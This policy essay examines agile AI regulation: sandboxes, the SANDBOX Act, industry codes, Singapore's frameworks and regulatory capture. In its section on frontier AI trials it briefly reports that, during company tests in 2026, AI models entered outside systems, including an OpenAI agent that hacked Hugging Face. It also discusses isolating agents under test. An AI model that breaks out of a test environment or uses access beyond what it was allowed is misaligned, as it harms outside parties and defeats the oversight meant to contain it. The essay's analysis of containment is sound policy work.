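The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, takes the opposite approach from the EU's. An AI company could apply to the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder its work. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also supports AI sandboxes across the country.

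Supporters argue that many regulations predate AI and obstruct it without protecting anyone, and that waiver applications would show Congress which regulations to change. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen object that the bill would excuse companies from rules meant to protect the public.

The length of the waivers is a particular problem. A company that has operated under an exemption for ten years will have built its business around it, and Congress would find it very hard to take the exemption away. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that the government would have helped to create it. A single two-year waiver of a specific rule, with published results, would be much easier to defend.

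### Objections to sandboxes

In a 2022 article on the FCA's sandbox, Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska warned of "riskwashing", in which official supervision makes a risky product look safer than it is. The Regulatory Review reports a similar criticism, that sandboxes give an appearance of legitimacy without dealing with risks to the whole system. The funding study can't show whether sandboxes make firms safer, because investors would also put in more money if firms only looked safer.

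The natural remedy is to publish the results, including the failures. The AI Act requires this only in part. National authorities must publish their annual reports or abstracts of them. An exit report becomes public only if the provider and the authority both agree, and a company whose trial went badly will presumably refuse.

Sandboxes also treat firms unequally, because participants get help or relief that their competitors do not. The World Economic Forum accepts that this is in tension with fair regulation and recommends open criteria and temporary support. These measures help, but they do not address differences between countries. Ahern warns that if national sandboxes interpret the AI Act differently, companies may choose whichever is most convenient.

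A sandbox also takes up a lot of a regulator's time and, in Ahern's phrase, helps "the chosen few, not the many", while an advice service can reach far more small firms. AI makes supervision even more demanding because one product can fall under several laws. Luxembourg's sandbox involves 11 authorities and innovation bodies. According to the OECD post, regulators often lack the technical expertise or project management skills to supervise complex AI systems. Israel has responded with a fund that supports both the regulators that launch sandboxes and the firms that join them.

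EU sandboxes are free for small firms, but sceptics cited by The Regulatory Review question whether these firms have the legal expertise to apply and to cope with the supervision. Liability for damage may also deter them. Removing that liability would be a mistake, however, because the person harmed would then bear the cost of someone else's experiment. Helping small firms with applications or insurance would be fairer.

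The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has argued that many sandboxes rest on weak legal and methodological foundations. Exemptions for selected firms can conflict with equal treatment and legal certainty, and a trial with a few hand-picked participants may reveal little about how a rule would work for everyone. Legislation can address the legal problems, and it has at least given trials in the EU, Italy and San Francisco a clear basis. The methodological problems are harder to address. Spain's trial covered 12 systems, which were enough to reveal where the AI Act is confusing but too few to show how often high-risk systems cause harm.

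### Trials of frontier AI

A sandbox protects the public mainly by keeping the trial small. San Francisco could cap the number of scooters, and a bad scooter could injure only the people near it. This protection is much weaker for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models. An agent with internet access can affect people who never joined the trial, and a single copy may be enough to do so. The authority can stop the test, but that helps only if it notices the problem in time.

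In 2026, AI models entered outside systems during companies' own tests, none of which was a regulatory sandbox. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The AI Act's sandboxes might not have covered these tests anyway, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions (*Testbed Europe*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). Joining a sandbox is also voluntary, so a developer could keep its riskiest tests out of one.

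A regulator could adapt the method by first requiring tests in an isolated environment, as some do for vehicles, and allowing internet access only after the system passes them. The regulator would need staff who could tell whether the isolation worked. The EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan, and participants in the OECD's webinar were still asking how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise such trials. Until institutions have that expertise, sandboxes are better suited to particular applications, such as a hiring tool or a bank's chatbot, where the regulator can limit who is exposed and knows which failures to look for.

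## Industry's part in making and enforcing rules

A regulator that lacks the expertise to supervise an AI system can hire more experts or let the companies that already employ them do part of the work. The World Economic Forum included the second option in its 2018 definition of agile governance, which describes policy development as "no longer limited to governments". The WEF treats this as a principle rather than an observation. Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie quote the full definition at length in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*. It adds that agile governance should contribute to "actual or perceived end-user value". "End user" is a software term that fits public policy poorly, since a person injured by a delivery drone may never have used one.

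The vocabulary of agile regulation came from a WEF council on the future of software, which published a call for agile governance in 2015. Its chair, Victoria Espinel, ran BSA, a trade association for software companies. Its members included executives from General Electric and Siemens, several academics and an adviser to the European Commission. Two of the council's four principles, "participation over control" and "self-organization over centralization", concern who governs rather than how often rules change.

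### From voluntary codes to co-regulation

The World Economic Forum toolkit ranks industry-led arrangements by how much the state is involved. At one end, firms regulate themselves with little open support from government. At the next level, the government supports a scheme without legislation. Further along, the state gives an industry body legal powers, such as licensing members of an occupation, or has it carry out a public authority's duties. At the far end, the regulator and the firms administer a law together. Arrangements backed by statute are called co-regulation.

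Technical standards can appear anywhere on this scale. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, which a recognised body approves by consensus among its members. Accredited organisations can then test whether a product conforms. A voluntary standard becomes close to compulsory once a law refers to it or large customers insist on it. The people who wrote it have in effect made a law without the scrutiny a legislature would give it. The WEF recognises this problem and wants a regulatory impact assessment for any co-regulation.

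Voluntary guidance can acquire some legal weight. Broekaert and Espinel (2018), in *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?*, write that the differing needs of American industries had long blocked common cybersecurity rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, instead collected best practices from companies, officials and privacy groups. Each firm could adopt the practices that suited it, and regulators could use the collection to judge whether a firm's controls were reasonable.

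The usual argument for soft law is that guidance can change without an amendment to the statute. Apolitical's *Agile governance: how to keep pace with technology*, an article on a website for public officials, gives the example of a British code of practice for testing self-driving vehicles, which spared Parliament from repeatedly amending the law. The code appeared in 2015, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Relying on soft law for those nine years was tolerable because few of these cars were on the road and companies were testing rather than selling them. Doing the same for a product that hundreds of millions of people already use would be much harder to defend.

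### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which companies are not required to follow, is the WEF's own example of soft law for AI. The government released it in January 2019 and issued a second edition a year later at the WEF's annual meeting in Davos. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) sets out the framework's two guiding principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be safe and centred on people. The WEF also helped write a guide that companies can use to assess themselves, according to *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020), a notice from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC).

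In January 2026 the government launched a version of the framework for AI agents, again in Davos, and called it a "living document". The drafters used feedback from public agencies and companies, according to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide at which points a person must approve its actions, test agents before use, and train the people who work with them. In October the government added a testing guide for agents and a scheme to accredit AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

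Few legislatures could have produced detailed rules for agents so early, but there is little evidence of what the framework has achieved. A year after the launch, Iswaran said in *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference* that companies in diverse sectors had "adopted or aligned their practices to it". A company can align its practices with a text by changing very little, and the government's published case studies come from firms that are presumably proud of their practices.

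The WEF's plan was for soft law to guide a technology until it matured and then give way to binding rules. Singapore has not adopted binding rules for AI in general. In September 2026 it still relied on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). This may be sensible, but it exposes a flaw in the plan, because AI keeps changing and a government that waits for it to mature may wait indefinitely. The number of people exposed to a system, or the harm it has already done, would be a better trigger for binding rules.

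### The conditions each body attaches

The OECD's practical guidance sets several limits on industry's role, while the WEF's 2018 definition sets none. Before relying on voluntary standards or codes, governments should check that their interests and those of business are sufficiently aligned, and that all innovators, including small firms, compete on equal terms. They also need timely data to monitor the results and credible sanctions for misconduct. The OECD adds that non-binding approaches "should not become a default option". Of these conditions, only the one on monitoring also appears in the Recommendation itself.

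By 2020 the WEF had come much closer to this position. Its toolkit says that industry-led governance works best where firms' incentives match the regulator's goals, and that governments may otherwise need to credibly threaten regulation. It says monitoring is generally necessary for success and sanctions can make a scheme more effective. It also warns that established firms may prefer not to update their own rules if the old ones keep competitors out.

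The remaining difference is the starting point. The OECD tells governments to justify each use of a voluntary approach with evidence, while the WEF tells regulators that they "need to leverage" the private sector's role. The OECD's starting point seems better because a ministry that followed it would have to explain why it had left a subject to industry.

### How voluntary arrangements have fared

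In its 2025 Outlook, the OECD judged that industry-led approaches had at times left the public "ill-protected", partly because they put innovation ahead of other aims. Its example was the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation, which Twitter, now X, left in May 2023. Platforms cannot opt out of the EU's Digital Services Act, which began to bind the largest of them three months later. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the act's transparency rules, which are narrower than the code's aims.

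The EU's code on illegal hate speech had a better record for some years. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in 2016 to review most valid complaints within 24 hours, and the Commission had civil society groups send complaints and record the responses. The companies assessed 40% within a day in the first round and 90% by 2020, but only 64% in 2022. They were still reviewing a majority, as promised, but the decline shows that measurement without sanctions cannot be relied on to hold firms to their best performance. The EU has since brought both codes within the framework of the Digital Services Act.

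The best-documented voluntary commitments on AI are those companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They made eight promises, including testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting what their systems can do. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

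A zero here means the company had disclosed nothing that earned a point. It does not prove that the company's weights were easy to steal, since firms have good reason to keep some security details private. But the public could not tell whether a company had quietly kept its promise or ignored it. The commitments would have failed the OECD's test because they gave the government no reliable way to monitor the results.

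A later scheme, run by the OECD, partly addresses this. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor the application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct* lists 13 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that promised to report how they manage AI risks. But reporting is voluntary and the companies describe their own practices, so the reports are more useful for comparing companies' claims than for checking them.

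The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a stronger design because it is backed by legal obligations in the AI Act. Companies can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act.

### The argument from regulatory capture

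In 1971 the American economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Such regulatory capture need not involve bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists superior expertise, the movement of staff between regulators and firms, and the power to set the agenda as common means of capture. Applied to agile regulation, the argument has three premises.

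Regulators depend on firms for information, and a firm that knows more than its regulator can choose which risks to mention. The WEF itself cites the knowledge gap between businesses and regulators as a reason to let industry manage risks, and Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world* says many regulators lack the capacity to respond to technological change.

The second premise is that close dialogue favours those with the resources to take part. The WEF concedes that small businesses and start-ups may be less well represented than established firms, and that citizens may find industry-led governance harder to scrutinise than ordinary regulation. The drafting of the EU's AI code was open to roughly a thousand participants, but the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that the big model developers had separate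 workshops with the people in charge of the drafts. Those developers had special knowledge of the products the code covered, but they also had the most to gain from a weak code.

Third, flexible rules leave more to negotiate, and the OECD accepts that they can give officials more discretion. A speed limit leaves a driver little to argue about, but regulators and companies have to work out case by case what a duty to keep risk "acceptable" means, and a large company can send lawyers and engineers to every meeting.

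These premises show that firms have the means and the opportunity to shape the rules, but not that they succeed. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of industry influence in the United States, and 15 of them described companies setting the agenda. The interviews are useful evidence about how influence works, but they are informed opinion and cannot show how different the rules would have been without industry influence.

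Rigid rules are also open to capture by industry. Stigler's examples included weight limits for lorries and occupational licences, both highly prescriptive. Frequent revision gives firms more chances to lobby, but it also gives governments more chances to undo what firms won earlier. Whether agile methods make capture worse therefore depends on who takes part in the revisions.

### The democratic objection

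Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official, raised a different objection in his 2018 book on multistakeholder governance, the practice of companies, governments and civil society making decisions together. Governments can claim to represent their citizens, however imperfectly. But in a multistakeholder group, the convener decides who counts as a stakeholder, nobody elects the members, and the people affected by their decisions cannot remove them. Better safeguards against capture would not solve this problem, because it would exist even if every company acted in good faith.

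Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, find a similar "democratic deficit" in AI. They argue that technical standards contain many value judgements, which publicly accountable bodies should make. For example, a standard for hiring tools might set how often a tool may wrongly reject qualified applicants and whether that rate may differ between men and women. An engineer can measure the rate but has no special authority to decide what rate is fair.

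Hadfield and Clark's remedy still gives private bodies a large role. In a 2023 version of the paper, they proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Broekaert and Espinel had suggested a similar arrangement for standards bodies in 2018, with governments as "super-regulators" that authorise the bodies and judge them by results. Elected governments would choose the goals, which answers much of the democratic objection. But a private regulator that competes for customers has a reason to be lenient, so the government would need enough expertise to detect leniency. Clark also has an interest in the matter because he co-founded Anthropic.

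Gleckman's point about conveners also applies to the WEF, which often produces its papers with companies. The consultancy Accenture was its partner on a 2024 paper about governing generative AI. In 2025 the WEF worked on regulatory innovation with Boston Consulting Group and the secretariat of the United Arab Emirates' cabinet, which was its partner in a platform for new approaches to regulation (World Economic Forum, 2025). Both consultancies sell advice on AI. The papers are not a neutral record of what society wants, though the partnerships do not make them wrong and the WEF names its partners openly.

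Mergenthaler and colleagues at the WEF concede part of the objection. They write that technology companies "do not have a political mandate" and that governments must find ways of working with them that the public accepts as legitimate. The objection is weaker against the OECD's version, in which governments consult widely but still make the decisions.

### Is "agile" a word for deregulation?

A blunter suspicion is that "agile" is a polite word for deregulation. The World Economic Forum (2019) complained of something similar, that people often treated sandboxes as merely places without rules and agile governance as merely "fast and cheap".

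Some of the WEF's material can be read as favouring lighter regulation of companies. Broekaert and Espinel write approvingly of best practices "in lieu of regulation", and the best-known success stories, such as Rwanda's drones and San Francisco's scooters, involve letting companies do something new. But the toolkit also features the hate speech code, which asked companies to do more than they had before. The OECD guidance also warns businesses that governments may return to stricter rules if businesses do not keep showing fair and ethical behaviour.

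A fair test of agile regulation is whether reviews can tighten rules as readily as they loosen them. A government that grants exemptions but has no plan for withdrawing them is deregulating. The OECD recommends starting with voluntary guidance and writing binding rules when the guidance fails. Singapore's approach falls between deregulation and the OECD's recommendation, since it keeps adding guidance but has not said what would count as failure.

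### How far the replies go

Defenders of industry's role reply that regulators cannot govern what they do not understand. The World Economic Forum (2021) argues that industry is often the first to notice sudden changes and new risks. This is true, but it supports the first premise of the capture argument. Regulators must therefore talk to firms, but it does not follow that firms should write the rules. A legal duty to report incidents and admit inspectors would supply much of the same information. Singapore's accredited testers could provide more, although they would have reason to please developers if developers chose and paid them.

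On the second premise, the WEF and the OECD both call for citizens and small firms to be heard. This reply is only partly successful, because preparing a technical response is expensive even for those invited to give one. Funding would help more. The EU already pays organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms to take part in writing European standards, and governments could do the same for AI codes.

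The WEF's third safeguard is to keep enforcement separate from experiments, so that the official who helped a company design its trial does not also decide whether to punish it. This addresses part of the third premise. But much of the bargaining happens earlier, when officials decide what a flexible rule requires or which exemption to grant. Two of the toolkit's recommendations are more useful at that stage. It calls for outside oversight of how industry schemes are designed, and for regulators to publish the support and safeguards in each experiment. If the terms were public, a competitor or consumer group could at least challenge a bargain it had no part in making.
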